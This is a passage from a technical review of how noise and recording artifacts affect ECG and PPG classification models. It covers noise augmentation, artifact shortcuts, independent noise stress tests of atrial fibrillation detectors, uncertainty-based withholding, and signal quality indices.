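
If every training recording is clean, nothing in training determines how the network should respond to the artifact. If the artifact is equally common with and without the disease, the fraction in brackets is 1, and the most accurate rule ignores the artifact.

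Suppose that 20% of the recordings show the disease, and that the artifact appears in 98% of these and in 2% of the rest. The artifact is then 49 times as common in recordings with the disease as in those without it. Its presence alone raises the probability of disease from 20% to 92%, and its absence lowers it to 0.5%. A network can score very well in training by detecting the artifact while learning little about the heart. Machine-learning researchers call such a rule a shortcut. It fails wherever the artifact and the disease no longer occur together.

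### Clean and noisy training compared

Two British studies from 2021 compared training on clean ECGs with training on noisy ones. Their models are outdated because they adapt a network built for photographs, but the studies' design separates the effects of training noise from those of test noise.

Venton, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise*, used 2,678 ECGs: 976 with AF, 784 with ST depression and 918 normal. They filtered the ECGs to make a clean set, then added recorded noise at 5 to 10 dB to make noisy sets. They turned one lead of each ECG into an image for the network to classify. One type of image, the scalogram, shows how strong each frequency is at each moment. The other, the attractor, shows the shape of the waveform but leaves out the heart rate.

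Trained and tested on clean ECGs, the network reached a macro F1 of 0.79 with scalograms and 0.70 with attractors. On noisy ECGs, its score fell by about 0.1 with scalograms and almost 0.2 with attractors, and it performed worst on normal ECGs. Baseline wander alone lowered the score by less than 0.04. When a network trained on noisy ECGs classified clean ones, its score fell by less than 0.05. The team therefore recommended training on clean data if every future recording will be filtered in a known way, and on noisy data otherwise. But they retrained only the network's last layers, so most of it could not adapt to the noise.

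Venton and Aston then varied the amount and source of the noise. They cleaned the same number of twelve-lead ECGs and made six noisy versions of them, using two sources of noise at SNRs of 10 to 15, 5 to 10 and 0 to 5 dB. One source was the recorded noise from moving volunteers. The other was whatever the cleaning had removed from the hospital ECGs, which they amplified and added back. The original ECGs had an average SNR of 18.5 dB, so to reach 0 to 5 dB they had to make the noise in a typical recording five to eight times larger.

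| Noise at 0 to 5 dB | Loss in F1 for the clean-trained network | Resulting F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded from moving volunteers | About 0.3 | About 0.5 |
| Filtered out of the hospital ECGs | About 0.1 | Between 0.7 and 0.8 |

Venton and Aston offer two reasons for the gap. No filter removes all noise, so the "clean" training ECGs probably still contained traces of the hospital noise, which exposed the network to some of it. The two types of noise also differed, because people walking about produce different artifacts from patients having a hospital ECG. A further comparison supports the second reason. The network trained on the heaviest hospital noise performed about as poorly on the volunteers' noise as the clean-trained network did, and the reverse was also true. Training on noise therefore seems to protect a network mainly against similar noise.

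The loss of performance on clean ECGs also depended on the source of the training noise. The network trained on the volunteers' noise largely kept its performance, while the one trained on hospital noise clearly lost some. One possible explanation, which the study did not test, is that the filters had removed parts of the heartbeat along with the noise. Amplifying those parts would give the network an exaggerated clue to the diagnosis that clean ECGs lack. The best score came from training and testing on clean ECGs, but a monitor on a moving patient rarely records a clean signal.

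### Noise augmentation step by step

Large collections of noisy ECGs with reliable diagnoses are scarce, so researchers usually make their own by adding noise to readable ECGs. This is called noise augmentation. It uses the same mixing procedure as a noise stress test, but during training:

noisy ECG = clean ECG + a × noise, where a = √(signal power / (noise power × 10^(SNR/10)))

Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *TolerantECG*, give a typical recipe:

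1. Convert the three records of the noise stress test database (baseline wander, muscle noise and electrode motion artifact) to the ECG's sampling rate, and cut a random 10-second stretch from each.
2. Include each type of noise with a probability of 0.7, and add the included ones together.
3. Pick an SNR at random between −10 and 0 dB, and scale the noise to match.
4. Add the noise to each of the twelve leads with a probability of 0.5.
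5. Keep the original diagnosis as the label, and draw new noise for the next round of training.

This noise is severe, with an amplitude more than three times the heartbeat's at −10 dB. But step 4 leaves six of the twelve leads clean on average, so the network can often diagnose from a clean lead. A single-lead patch or watch has no other leads to use when its signal is noisy.

Before teaching the network any diagnoses, Nguyen and colleagues trained it on about 800,000 ECGs to produce similar summaries of clean and noisy versions of the same recording. One copy of the network, the "student", received the original ECG, a filtered copy and eight heavily corrupted versions. Another copy, the "teacher", received only the original and the filtered copy. Training penalised the student for differences between its summary and the teacher's. The teacher's weights were a running average of the student's,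 so both improved together. A second teacher did the same for ECGs with missing leads, and training alternated between the two. The network also learned to match each ECG to a written report.

The team then trained TolerantECG and several rival models on a mixture of original and corrupted ECGs to recognise 71 diagnostic and descriptive labels. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC).

| Model | Original ECGs | Noisy ECGs | Noisy ECGs with missing leads |
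|---|---|---|---|
| TolerantECG | 0.915 | 0.912 | 0.893 |
| BYOL | 0.895 | 0.883 | 0.866 |
| SimCLR | 0.876 | 0.871 | 0.847 |
| ECG-FM | 0.874 | 0.869 | 0.861 |
| METS | 0.847 | 0.823 | 0.771 |

TolerantECG's score fell by only 0.003 with noise, but the scores of SimCLR and ECG-FM fell by only 0.005. All the models were trained on noisy ECGs in the last stage of training, which may explain much of their resistance. No version was trained on clean ECGs alone, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from noise augmentation and how much from the network's design. In tests that removed parts of TolerantECG, a version that learned only from written reports deteriorated more when noise and missing leads occurred together, and a version with one teacher for both problems generally did worse than the version with two.

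*LiLAW* (2025), a paper on weighting training examples, reports a more direct comparison on single heartbeats. Adding random noise and offsets to half of the training heartbeats raised accuracy from 93.60% to 96.80% but lowered the AUC from 0.9982 to 0.9907. The network classified more heartbeats correctly at its decision threshold but ranked them slightly less well from least to most suspicious. Whether the noise helped therefore depends on the metric. The noise was also synthetic and lacked the abrupt shifts that a moving electrode causes.

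Lunelli, Nicolson and colleagues (2025), in *BenchECG and xECG*, altered ECGs without adding any recorded noise. To make their network, xECG, insensitive to baseline wander, they separated everything below 0.5 Hz from each ECG in a training batch, shuffled these slow drifts, and added each one to a different ECG. They also set leads other than lead II to zero with a probability of 0.2. With a probability of 0.1 they changed the height of the whole ECG by up to 10%, and with the same probability they imitated sensor noise:

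altered ECG(t) = ECG(t) × (1 + 0.6 × random noise(t))

Because this formula multiplies the ECG by the noise, it disturbs the tall QRS complexes most and barely changes the flat stretches between beats. Real muscle noise is just as strong in the flat stretches, where it can hide P waves, so training with this formula probably prepares a model poorly for muscle noise.

xECG achieved the highest average score on the team's benchmark of ten tasks, but the team did not measure what the augmentations contributed. Two of the tasks use signals prone to motion artifact, and there the same network did almost as well without any of the preliminary training. For finding R peaks during intense exercise, to within a tolerance of 20 milliseconds, the F1 score was 0.968 with it and 0.966 without. For detecting AF from a wrist PPG, the AUC was 0.887 with it and 0.876 without. The large gains came on other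 tasks, such as classifying individual heartbeats in half-hour recordings, so the benchmark is weak evidence that these augmentations protect against noise.

Some training methods imitate the noise of one setting. An automated external defibrillator must decide whether a rhythm needs a shock while chest compressions distort the ECG. *Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR Using the Existing ECG Channel* (2026) describes a network whose training segments normally combine an ECG with compression artifact at −6 to 0 dB. Of these segments, 70% also contain clinical noise, which always includes electrode motion artifact and may include baseline wander (probability 0.8) and muscle noise (probability 0.4).

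The compression recordings came from patients in asystole, whose hearts had no electrical activity. If compressions had appeared only in the asystole examples, the network could have learned to associate compressions with asystole, and would have withheld shocks from patients who needed them. Mixing the compression artifact into the other rhythms keeps the network from using it to identify asystole.

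Models can become robust to noise without noise augmentation. *TRACE* (2026) presents a network trained without it. When its developers added noise to ECGs from two public collections, the network outperformed others trained by the same recipe, though a model with far more preliminary training did better on a third collection.

### When the artifact goes with the diagnosis

Varam, Najafi and Atienza (2026), in *Mixed Signals*, deliberately created an artifact shortcut. They trained a network to recognise five categories of ECG, including myocardial infarction (heart attack), after altering the training ECGs so that an artifact appeared in 98% of those with infarction and 2% of the others. They did this separately for mains hum, a calibration pulse at the start of the recording, and a machine setting called a "muscle filter" that removes detail above about 20 Hz. They then tested each network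 on ECGs from an imaginary second hospital, where the artifact appeared in a random half of the recordings.

The AUC for infarction at the second hospital was only 0.67 to 0.69. To confirm the cause, the team checked how often the artifact alone could reverse the network's decision on infarction.

| Artifact | Infarction decisions the artifact could reverse |
|---|---|
| Calibration pulse | 91% |
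| Mains hum | 81% |
| Muscle filter | 75% |

These percentages show how much harm a shortcut can do, but they are little guide to how often one arises. Few real artifacts track a diagnosis as closely as 98% to 2%, and the team used only networks that the shortcut had clearly harmed. They also required that removing the artifact from the test ECGs recover less than 80% of the loss. A network can meet that condition because it has also learned from the artifact's absence. If it has learned to associate the absence of mains hum with "no infarction", a notch filter that removes the hum from every ECG makes every patient look healthier.

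Fixing the problem therefore requires changing the network. Varam and colleagues told three large language models that the network performed worse at a second hospital, and let them inspect and edit its weights directly. Two of the models identified all three artifacts, and the third identified two. After the edits, the artifact could reverse at most 14% of infarction decisions, and the AUC rose to between 0.83 and 0.86 in all but one case, where it reached 0.79.

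Conventional retraining on 500 labelled ECGs from the second hospital did slightly better still, by 0.007 to 0.029. One of the retraining methods, noise augmentation, added the artifact to ECGs at random. This works because it makes the artifact equally common in ECGs with and without the disease, but the engineer has to know which artifact to add. Each language model had only one attempt at each network, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

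### A shortcut nobody planted

A similar shortcut arose unintentionally in a 2025 competition to detect Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that can damage the heart. *Detection of Chagas Disease from the ECG* (Reyna, Koscova and colleagues, 2025) describes three public training collections.

| Collection | Country | ECGs | Labelled as Chagas |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODE-15% | Brazil | 335,621 | 1.92% |
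| SaMi-Trop | Brazil | 1,631 | 100% |
| PTB-XL | Germany | 21,779 | 0% |

The organisers assumed that the German patients were free of Chagas disease because it is not endemic in Europe. Brazil's mains electricity runs mostly at 60 Hz and Germany's at 50 Hz, so faint mains hum in a recording can reveal the country, which helps predict the label. In *On Spurious Features When Predicting Chagas*, Dupont and Povinelli found that a simple classifier using a single feature from these frequencies predicted the label better than chance. More sophisticated models learned the same cue.

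The strength of the shortcut depends on which collections a team uses. In all three combined, every German recording is negative, but only 2.4% of Brazilian recordings are positive, compared with 2.2% of the whole training set. CODE-15% relies on patients' own reports of their diagnosis, so a team might reasonably leave it out to avoid wrong labels. Every remaining Brazilian recording would then be positive and every German one negative, so mains frequency would predict the label almost perfectly.

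Dupont and Povinelli suppressed the mains frequencies and then looked for other misleading features. They trained a small decision tree on each feature and compared its errors between Chagas-positive patients from the two Brazilian collections, and between negative patients from Germany and from CODE-15%. If the errors differed by more than chance would explain, they discarded the feature. This test can catch differences between recording machines that nobody has thought of. It can also discard real signs of disease, because the SaMi-Trop patients all had heart damage from Chagas, while many of the people in CODE-15% who reported the infection may not have had any.

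It is hard to detect a shortcut from a fall in performance alone, as the competition's hidden test data show. The score was the share of true cases that a model ranked among the 5% of patients most likely to have the disease. The teams' median score was 0.279 on the validation data. It was 15% lower on a collection of similar patients recorded with different machines, and 64% lower on a third Brazilian collection, which also used different machines but had more patients without symptoms. All the hidden data came from Brazil, so using mains frequency to recognise the country would not have helped a model. But milder disease is also harder to detect, and Reyna and colleagues did not separate the two causes.

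### Plausible shortcuts

Evidence for shortcuts based on the hospital or the recording device is mostly indirect. In the study of Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome described earlier, a classifier could tell two ECG collections apart even after filtering. If a disease is more common in one collection, a diagnostic network could use the same differences. Finding out whether a network actually does so would require a test like that of Varam and colleagues, which changes the artifact but not the heartbeat.

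There is little direct evidence that models learn to treat patient movement as a sign of disease, but it is plausible. Exertion can cause both ischaemia and noise, and breathlessness or shivering also changes the recording. A network trained on such recordings might predict ischaemia partly because the patient was moving. It would then raise false alarms in healthy people who exercise and miss ischaemia in patients at rest.

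A quality filter offers little protection against these shortcuts. A calibration pulse or faint mains hum leaves every heartbeat readable, and a muscle filter can make an ECG look cleaner, so a quality index would be unlikely to reject these recordings. Removing noisy recordings from the training set is also risky. If noise and disease tend to occur together, it excludes a larger share of the sick patients than of the healthy ones, leaving the network fewer examples from which to learn the disease itself.

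## How much performance falls when recordings are noisy

In noise tests published in 2026, the drop in a trained model's performance varied widely. In one test, muscle noise made a network miss five out of six windows containing atrial fibrillation (AF). In another, baseline wander at 6 dB reduced a heartbeat classifier's performance by half a percentage point. Much of this difference comes from how the researchers designed their tests.

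### Three AF networks under recorded noise

The muscle noise result comes from Vektarytė and colleagues, who tested three networks that other teams had designed to detect AF. CTRhythm combines convolutional and transformer layers. MFEGNet tries to suppress noise by setting weak internal signals to zero. MGCNet has two branches, one for the waveform and one for a spectrogram, an image of how strong each frequency is at each moment.

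The team trained the networks on 98 day-long Holter recordings from Japan and tested them on 23 ten-hour recordings from the MIT-BIH Atrial Fibrillation Database. They trained each network five times on different groups of patients and averaged the results. They then repeated the test after adding muscle noise, electrode motion artifact or baseline wander from the noise stress test database to every 10-second window. They chose the noise's range at random for each window, between 0.2 and 2 times the range of the ECG, so the noise spanned a wider range than the ECG in more than half of the windows.

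| Network | Added noise | Macro F1 | AF recall | AF precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRhythm | None | 0.865 | 0.728 | 0.956 |
| | Muscle noise | 0.531 | 0.169 | 0.914 |
| | Electrode motion | 0.585 | 0.251 | 0.888 |
| | Baseline wander | 0.594 | 0.270 | 0.911 |
| MFEGNet | None | 0.860 | 0.810 | 0.869 |
| | Muscle noise | 0.673 | 0.434 | 0.868 |
| | Electrode motion | 0.643 | 0.399 | 0.815 |
| | Baseline wander | 0.658 | 0.430 | 0.851 |
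| MGCNet | None | 0.787 | 0.616 | 0.867 |
| | Muscle noise | 0.627 | 0.437 | 0.663 |
| | Electrode motion | 0.634 | 0.468 | 0.649 |
| | Baseline wander | 0.603 | 0.399 | 0.755 |

CTRhythm had the best macro F1 without added noise and the worst with it. Its precision barely changed, so a doctor who checked only the windows it labeled as AF would have noticed little wrong. The published scores imply that about 40% of the test windows contained AF, or 400 in every 1,000. CTRhythm would find about 290 of those 400 without added noise and about 70 with muscle noise. Its accuracy fell from 0.877 to 0.663, while a program that never reported AF would reach about 0.60.

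Under muscle noise, MGCNet flagged AF about as often as before, but was wrong more often. In the same 1,000 windows, its correct detections would fall from about 245 to 175 and its false detections would rise from about 40 to 90. MFEGNet also missed about half of the AF windows it had previously found, but without this loss of precision.

Vektarytė and colleagues suggest that noise pushed the scores of many AF windows below the decision threshold. If so, a lower threshold might recover some of them but also produce more false reports of AF. The team did not test this or publish an area under the curve (AUC), which would show whether the networks still ranked AF windows above the others.

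It is unclear which of the two more robust networks handles noise better. The team concluded that MGCNet kept the highest AF recall under noise, but MFEGNet did better under baseline wander, and the two were almost equal under muscle noise. Recall also varied widely across the five trained copies of MFEGNet, with a mean of 0.434 and a standard deviation of 0.225 under muscle noise.

The losses under baseline wander are the easiest to avoid. The study describes no filtering before the networks, although a high-pass filter would have removed much of the drift. Those results therefore apply to raw drift, which few monitors would let through. The results for muscle noise and electrode motion are harder to dismiss, because both overlap with the ECG in frequency.

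### Movement artifacts in a pulse recording

Sološenko, Vargova and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test for the photoplethysmogram (PPG) in *Effect of Photoplethysmogram Artifacts on Uncertainty in Atrial Fibrillation Detection*. They compared two atrial fibrillation (AF) detectors on 25-second signals. The first was a convolutional network that read the waveform directly. The second located the pulses, computed seven measures of irregularity from the intervals between them, and passed these to a small neural network. This detector also received a signal quality index, defined as the share of the signal in which the pulses matched a template.

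The team trained both detectors on wrist recordings from 34 patients in cardiac rehabilitation, 15 of whom had AF, without excluding any signals for poor quality. It simulated the test signals because real wrist recordings already contain artifacts that would make the comparison less clear. The simulator generated a pulse for each beat, using beat-to-beat intervals from real ECGs, and added random noise with the frequency content and strength of artifacts measured in earlier recordings.

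The four artifact types were device displacement (the sensor shifts on the skin), forearm motion, hand motion and poor contact. Displacement was by far the strongest, with an average amplitude about 14 times that of poor contact. Each artifact lasted 4, 8 or 12 seconds. The team applied all 12 combinations of type and duration to the same 20,000 signals, half of them with AF, giving 260,000 signals including the clean ones.

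The table shows sensitivity and specificity on clean signals and with the longest artifacts.

| Artifact | Waveform network: sensitivity | Waveform network: specificity | Interval-based detector: sensitivity | Interval-based detector: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Device displacement, 12 s | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Forearm motion, 12 s | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
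| Hand motion, 12 s | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Poor contact, 12 s | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

Twelve seconds of displacement lowered sensitivity by 0.52 for the waveform network and by 0.31 for the interval-based detector. The network's specificity hardly changed with any artifact, so its additional errors were mostly missed AF, as with CTRhythm.

The detectors also responded differently to the length of an artifact. The waveform network got abruptly worse as soon as an artifact appeared, and a longer artifact made comparatively little difference. Z-score normalisation may be part of the reason, since a very large artifact shrinks every pulse in the window even if it is short. The interval-based detector got worse more steadily, since a longer artifact corrupts more of the intervals. With 4 seconds of displacement, the waveform network made two to four times as many errors as the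 interval-based detector.

False beats usually make an interval-based detector report AF that is not there. Poor contact had this effect on this detector, reducing specificity more than sensitivity, but displacement mainly made it miss real AF. It may have missed AF because its inputs include a quality index, and it learned during training to report AF less readily when quality is low. The study did not test a version without the index.

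Sološenko and colleagues propose running both detectors and switching to the waveform network when the interval-based one gives an uncertain result and the artifact is long. Their results support this for poor contact but not for displacement, where the interval-based detector was still clearly better after 12 seconds. A switching rule would have to depend on the type of artifact as well as its length.

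### Letting a detector withhold its answer

A detector that recognised its own doubtful decisions could withhold them, which would make a separate quality filter less necessary. Sološenko and colleagues tested this with conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of plausible labels instead of a single one. It works in three steps:

1. Take signals with known labels that played no part in training. For each, subtract the score the detector gave the correct label from 1. The result is small when the detector was confident and right.
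2. Find the value q that 90% of these results do not exceed.
3. For a new signal, keep every label for which 1 minus its score is at most q.

The set can contain one label, both or neither. The detector gives an answer only if exactly one label remains. The outcome depends on q, as these invented values show:

| Score for AF | Result if q = 0.3 | Result if q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | AF | AF |
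| 0.55 | Neither label | Both labels |
| 0.35 | Neither label | No AF |
| 0.10 | No AF | No AF |

If new signals resemble those used to choose q, the set of labels will include the correct one at least 90% of the time. Statisticians call this 90% the coverage level. It is unrelated to the share of segments that pass a quality filter.

At the 90% level, withholding uncertain decisions removed 36% to 64% of the interval-based detector's false positives, depending on the artifact, but only 6% to 12% of the waveform network's. With 12-second artifacts, the interval-based detector withheld 26% to 34% of its decisions and the network withheld 4% to 6%.

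One reason is that artifacts moved many of the interval-based detector's scores towards the middle of the scale, where they count as uncertain. But the network's scores stayed in two clusters, so they indicated about as much confidence in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

The 90% level also happened to suit the network better. On clean signals, the interval-based detector was wrong 6% of the time, less than the 10% the method allows, so q was below 0.5 and neither label qualified for a band of middling scores. The network was wrong 11% of the time, slightly more than the allowance, so q was just above 0.5 and both labels qualified only in a narrow band of scores. At the 95% level, the interval-based detector did better. It withheld only 2% of its decisions on clean signals, because its 6% error rate was now just above the allowance, while the network withheld 27%. At 99%, the network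 never gave "no AF" as its decision, because its AF score never fell below 0.16 and the AF label always qualified.

The difference between the two detectors therefore depends partly on the chosen level, and the team warns against comparing detectors only by their share of uncertain decisions.

Withholding uncertain decisions also doesn't help when the detector confidently misses AF. With 12 seconds of displacement, the network missed 60% of the AF signals and marked 6% of all signals as uncertain. Half of the test signals had AF, so even if every uncertain signal was a missed case, the network confidently labelled at least 48% of the AF signals as normal. The 90% guarantee covers only clean signals, because the team set q on artifact-free signals to keep artifacts from loosening the threshold.

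A second measure of uncertainty was no better as a warning. In Monte Carlo dropout, the detector analyses the same signal many times (here 50), each time with a random selection of its internal units switched off. The team averaged the scores and computed the entropy of the average, which is highest at 0.5. Under displacement, the interval-based detector missed up to 37% of AF cases, yet its entropy was lower than that of the waveform network on clean signals, which missed only 8%. Applying the same entropy limit to both detectors would therefore have let through the less reliable answers.

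### Milder results from developers' own tests

*DeepArrhythmia* describes a system that labels each heartbeat as normal, supraventricular (starting above the ventricles), ventricular or fusion (a blend of a normal and a ventricular beat). A peak detector finds the beats, other software measures them, and a language model combines the measurements with the signal and an image of the trace. The developers added noise to 400 ten-second segments containing 5,374 beats.

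They reported macro F1 and micro F1. Micro F1 pools all beats before computing the score, so the common normal beats dominate it.

| Added noise | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.848 | 0.561 |
| Baseline wander, 6 dB | 0.843 | 0.541 |
| Random noise, 12 dB | 0.841 | 0.541 |
| Random noise, 6 dB | 0.820 | 0.487 |

The baseline wander did little harm because the system removes drift with a median filter. The random noise was Gaussian, with an independent error drawn from a bell curve added to each sample. At 6 dB it mainly affected the rarer classes, which depend more on the shape of the beat. The F1 score fell from 0.848 to 0.755 for ventricular beats, but only from 0.916 to 0.899 for normal beats.

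But the developers kept the R peaks and RR intervals at their clean values in this test to separate the effect of a distorted waveform from that of misplaced beats, which they tested separately. Adding a false R peak between two real beats lowered micro F1 by 4.3 points, more than the 2.8 points lost to random noise at 6 dB. For supraventricular beats, which the system recognises largely by their timing, F1 fell by 0.302. The system also labelled 63% of the false beats as arrhythmic. In a real recording, noise distorts the waveform and misplaces beats at the same time, and the combined loss has not been measured.

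*TRACE* tested how well ten models assigned diagnostic categories to twelve-lead ECGs damaged in one of three ways. The first was added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation one fifth of each lead's, giving a signal-to-noise ratio of 14 dB. The second was an added 0.2 Hz sine wave, at about 3 dB. The third was setting two randomly chosen leads to zero, as if electrodes had come off. The table gives macro F1 for five of the models on PTB-XL, the German ECG collection.

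| Model | No damage | Gaussian noise | Slow drift | Two leads missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 0.726 | 0.721 | 0.521 | 0.673 |
| FCN, a plain convolutional network | 0.719 | 0.718 | 0.276 | 0.621 |
| MAE, first trained to fill in hidden parts of ECGs | 0.689 | 0.689 | 0.593 | 0.667 |
| ECGFounder, first trained on over 10 million ECGs | 0.712 | 0.679 | 0.665 | 0.672 |
| HeartLang, first trained on 800,000 ECGs | 0.688 | 0.676 | 0.218 | 0.552 |

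No model was best in every column. ECGFounder lost more than the other four under Gaussian noise and the least under drift. Despite extensive pretraining, HeartLang did worse under drift than the much smaller FCN. The loss also depended on the patients. Inception1D lost 0.01 to Gaussian noise on PTB-XL but 0.13 on a collection from the US state of Georgia.

The drift was so harmful because the developers added it after the high-pass filter. The filter would have removed most of a 0.2 Hz wave added before it. The result therefore mainly shows the risk of a missing or wrongly configured filter.

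Li and colleagues tested DCGCNet, a network that detects atrial fibrillation (AF) from any combination of leads, on ten-second hospital ECGs. They added artificial drift, mains interference and muscle noise, raising the strength in steps until the artifact was as large as the ECG. AUC fell only marginally at 0.32 times the ECG's amplitude, their reference level for people moving about. DCGCNet also did better than RawECGNet, an older AF network, at every strength. However, DCGCNet had been trained on random noise and drift of up to 0.8 times the signal's amplitude, so part of this test resembled its training.

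### Why the tests disagree

The tests of ECG models differ in several ways at once:

| Test | Noise | Strength | Drift filter after adding noise | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vektarytė and colleagues | Recorded | 0.2 to 2 times the ECG's range | None described | 0.15 to 0.33 macro F1 |
| *DeepArrhythmia* | Synthetic | Up to 6 dB | Yes | 0.02 (drift) or 0.07 (random noise) macro F1 |
| *TRACE*, its own model on PTB-XL | Synthetic | 14 dB (random noise) or 3 dB (drift) | No | 0.005 (random noise) or 0.21 (drift) macro F1 |
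| Li and colleagues, DCGCNet | Synthetic | 0.32 times the ECG's amplitude | None described | Marginal, in AUC |

Filtering probably explains most of the disagreement about drift. DeepArrhythmia filtered out the drift and its performance fell by 0.02, while TRACE did not filter it out and its performance fell by ten times as much.

The source of the noise matters more when the noise is faster. Gaussian noise is equally strong throughout the window and has no sudden steps, and a convolutional layer can weaken it by averaging neighbouring samples. Recorded muscle noise, by contrast, comes in bursts. None of the three developers' tests included electrode motion artifact, which can imitate a heartbeat. The TRACE experiment also added independent noise to each of the twelve leads, and such noise partly cancels when a network combines the leads, which is impossible with a single-lead monitor.

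The tests also differed in noise strength. The noise in the independent test spanned 1.1 times the ECG's range on average, about three times the reference level for DCGCNet. Half of the windows were therefore much noisier than ordinary walking would make them.

The choice of metric can also hide a failure. Suppose a network gives every AF window a score of 0.8 and every other window 0.2, and noise then halves all the scores. AF windows still rank above the others, so the AUC stays at a perfect 1, but at a threshold of 0.5 the network no longer detects any AF. DCGCNet's recall could therefore have fallen as CTRhythm's did, even though its AUC was stable. A hospital that uses a fixed threshold needs to know the recall.

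Finally, it matters who runs the test, as MGCNet shows. Its developers, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Generalizable Atrial Fibrillation Detection from ECG Using Time-Frequency Fusion*, credit it with "anti-interference capability". In the independent test it lost between a quarter and a third of its AF recall under every type of noise. But the two teams' results already differed on the same database before anyone added noise:

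| MGCNet on the MIT-BIH Atrial Fibrillation Database | AF recall | AF precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' test | 0.915 | 0.951 | 0.951 |
| Independent test, 10-second windows | 0.616 | 0.867 | 0.814 |

The network's developers had trained it on a Chinese collection instead of the Japanese one. They also filtered the signals to between 0.5 and 40 Hz and altered the training ECGs with mild random noise, gaps, and changes in amplitude and speed. Vektarytė and colleagues describe none of these steps, so their version of the network may have been less well prepared. It also did better on 30-second windows than on 10-second ones (macro F1 of 0.841 versus 0.787), but they tested the effect of noise only on the 10-second windows.

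The developers also filtered the test data for quality, keeping only segments with AF or a normal rhythm that passed an automatic check of the R peaks and the waveform. Twenty-three recordings of about 10 hours each contain roughly 82,800 ten-second segments, of which 58,771 remained. Selecting by rhythm and signal quality thus removed about 29% of the data, and the published recall does not cover AF in the segments that failed the check.

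Neither result is neutral, because developers know how to get the best from their own network and have an interest in a favourable test, while outsiders may train it less well. The independent figures are a better guide to what a hospital would see if it retrained a published network without the original preparation. The smaller losses are more plausible for a well-filtered recording with light noise.

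### What added noise leaves out

Even a fair test with added noise measures the loss on noisy windows, not the loss over a day of monitoring. If 10% of AF windows were as noisy as those in the muscle noise test, CTRhythm's overall recall would fall from 0.73 to 0.67. If half were, it would fall to 0.45. Predicting performance on a ward or at home also requires knowing how often each level of noise occurs, which varies with the patient and the time of day. Sološenko and colleagues note that PPG artifacts are more common in the daytime, when people move their arms more.

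The timing of the noise also matters. These tests score windows separately, but a Holter report combines thousands of them. A detector has many chances to find AF that lasts for hours, between bursts of noise, but may have no chance to find a two-minute episode if the patient is walking throughout.

The simulation of "poor contact" also only added noise to a complete pulse, whereas a loose wristband can make the pulse disappear. A real loss of contact could therefore lower performance more than the simulated one did. Climbing stairs moves the sensor and raises the heart rate at the same time, but the simulated artifacts were added to signals whose rhythm was unrelated to the movement. The simulation left out changes in the pulse caused by breathing, temperature and stress.

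The "clean" Holter recordings already contain some artifacts because people wear the monitors while going about their day, so a model's score may be reduced before anyone adds noise. Simulated signals avoid this problem, but they may lack other features of real ones. Instead of adding noise, researchers can grade real recordings by quality and compare a model's accuracy between the grades. This captures natural artifacts, but the patients with the worst recordings may also have the rhythms that are hardest to classify.

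## How signal quality indices are computed and how well they match expert judgement

A real recording has no clean version to compare it with, so a signal quality index (SQI) has to rely on properties that readable heartbeats have and noise usually lacks. Many later ECG indices adapt those that Li, Mark and Clifford designed for intensive care monitors in *Robust heart rate estimation from multiple asynchronous noisy sources* (2007).

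### How the samples are distributed

An ECG stays near its baseline most of the time and leaves it briefly at each QRS complex. Kurtosis measures this pattern:

kurtosis = average of ((sample − mean) / standard deviation)⁴

Kurtosis uses the fourth power of each sample's deviation from the mean, which gives most of the weight to rare, extreme samples. Random noise with a bell-shaped distribution has a kurtosis of 3 and pure mains interference has 1.5, while a clean ECG in normal rhythm generally exceeds 5. Li, Mark and Clifford therefore accept a 10-second window if its kurtosis is above 5. Muscle noise is harder to detect this way because its kurtosis is around 5.

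A single spike can make a window with no heartbeat pass the kurtosis check. If an electrode has come off and the lead records a constant voltage except for one stray sample in a window of 2,500, the kurtosis is about 2,500, which is high enough to pass.

Skewness uses the third power instead:

skewness = average of ((sample − mean) / standard deviation)³

Cubing keeps the sign of each sample's deviation from the mean, so skewness shows whether the extreme samples lie mostly above or below the mean. Symmetrical noise has a skewness near zero, but so does a clean lead whose QRS complex swings as far down as up. A value near zero therefore does not prove that the lead is noisy. Zhao and Zhang (2018), in *SQI Quality Evaluation Mechanism of Single-Lead ECG Signal*, judged skewness less robust than kurtosis and left it out of their ECG index.

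Skewness has done better on the PPG. Elgendi (2016), in *Optimal Signal Quality Index for Photoplethysmogram Signals*, compared eight indices on 106 one-minute recordings, and skewness was the best at separating excellent recordings from all others, with an F1 score of 87.2%. It beat the perfusion index, which several manufacturers of pulse oximeters use:

perfusion index = 100 × height of the pulsatile part / steady level

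A strong pulse raises this ratio, but so does a movement that makes the trace swing widely. The comparison probably overstates how well all eight indices perform. Elgendi joined 20-second pieces from different people into one-minute recordings, then repeated the process to double the number of recordings. Each recording used to test a classifier therefore probably contained pieces that were also used to train it.

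Filtering can also raise the skewness of a useless PPG. Liang, Elgendi and colleagues (2018) tested 90 filter settings on 219 recordings of about two seconds each in *An optimal filter for short photoplethysmogram signals*. Their preferred filter raised skewness in all three quality groups, including the 51 recordings in which experts had found only noise. They counted this as better quality, but a filter cannot restore a pulse that the sensor did not record. A skewness threshold chosen on raw signals may therefore accept filtered noise.

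### Where the power lies

Since most of the power of a QRS complex lies around 10 Hz, Li, Mark and Clifford compute how much of the trace's power falls in that band:

QRS-band share = power from 5 to 14 Hz / power from 5 to 50 Hz

One signal quality index measures the share of ECG power in the QRS frequency band, and values between 0.5 and 0.8 are considered acceptable. Muscle noise lowers the share by adding power at higher frequencies. Electrode motion that resembles QRS complexes raises it, so the range has an upper limit.

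Motion artifact and muscle noise can offset each other's effect on the share. Suppose a window contains no heartbeat, only these two kinds of noise at equal power. If 90% of the artifact's power and 30% of the muscle noise's power are in the QRS band, the share is 0.6, in the middle of the accepted range. The formula also ignores mains hum at 60 Hz and everything below 5 Hz, where most motion artifact lies.

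Relative baseline power covers the slow end of the spectrum. Zhao and Zhang define it as:

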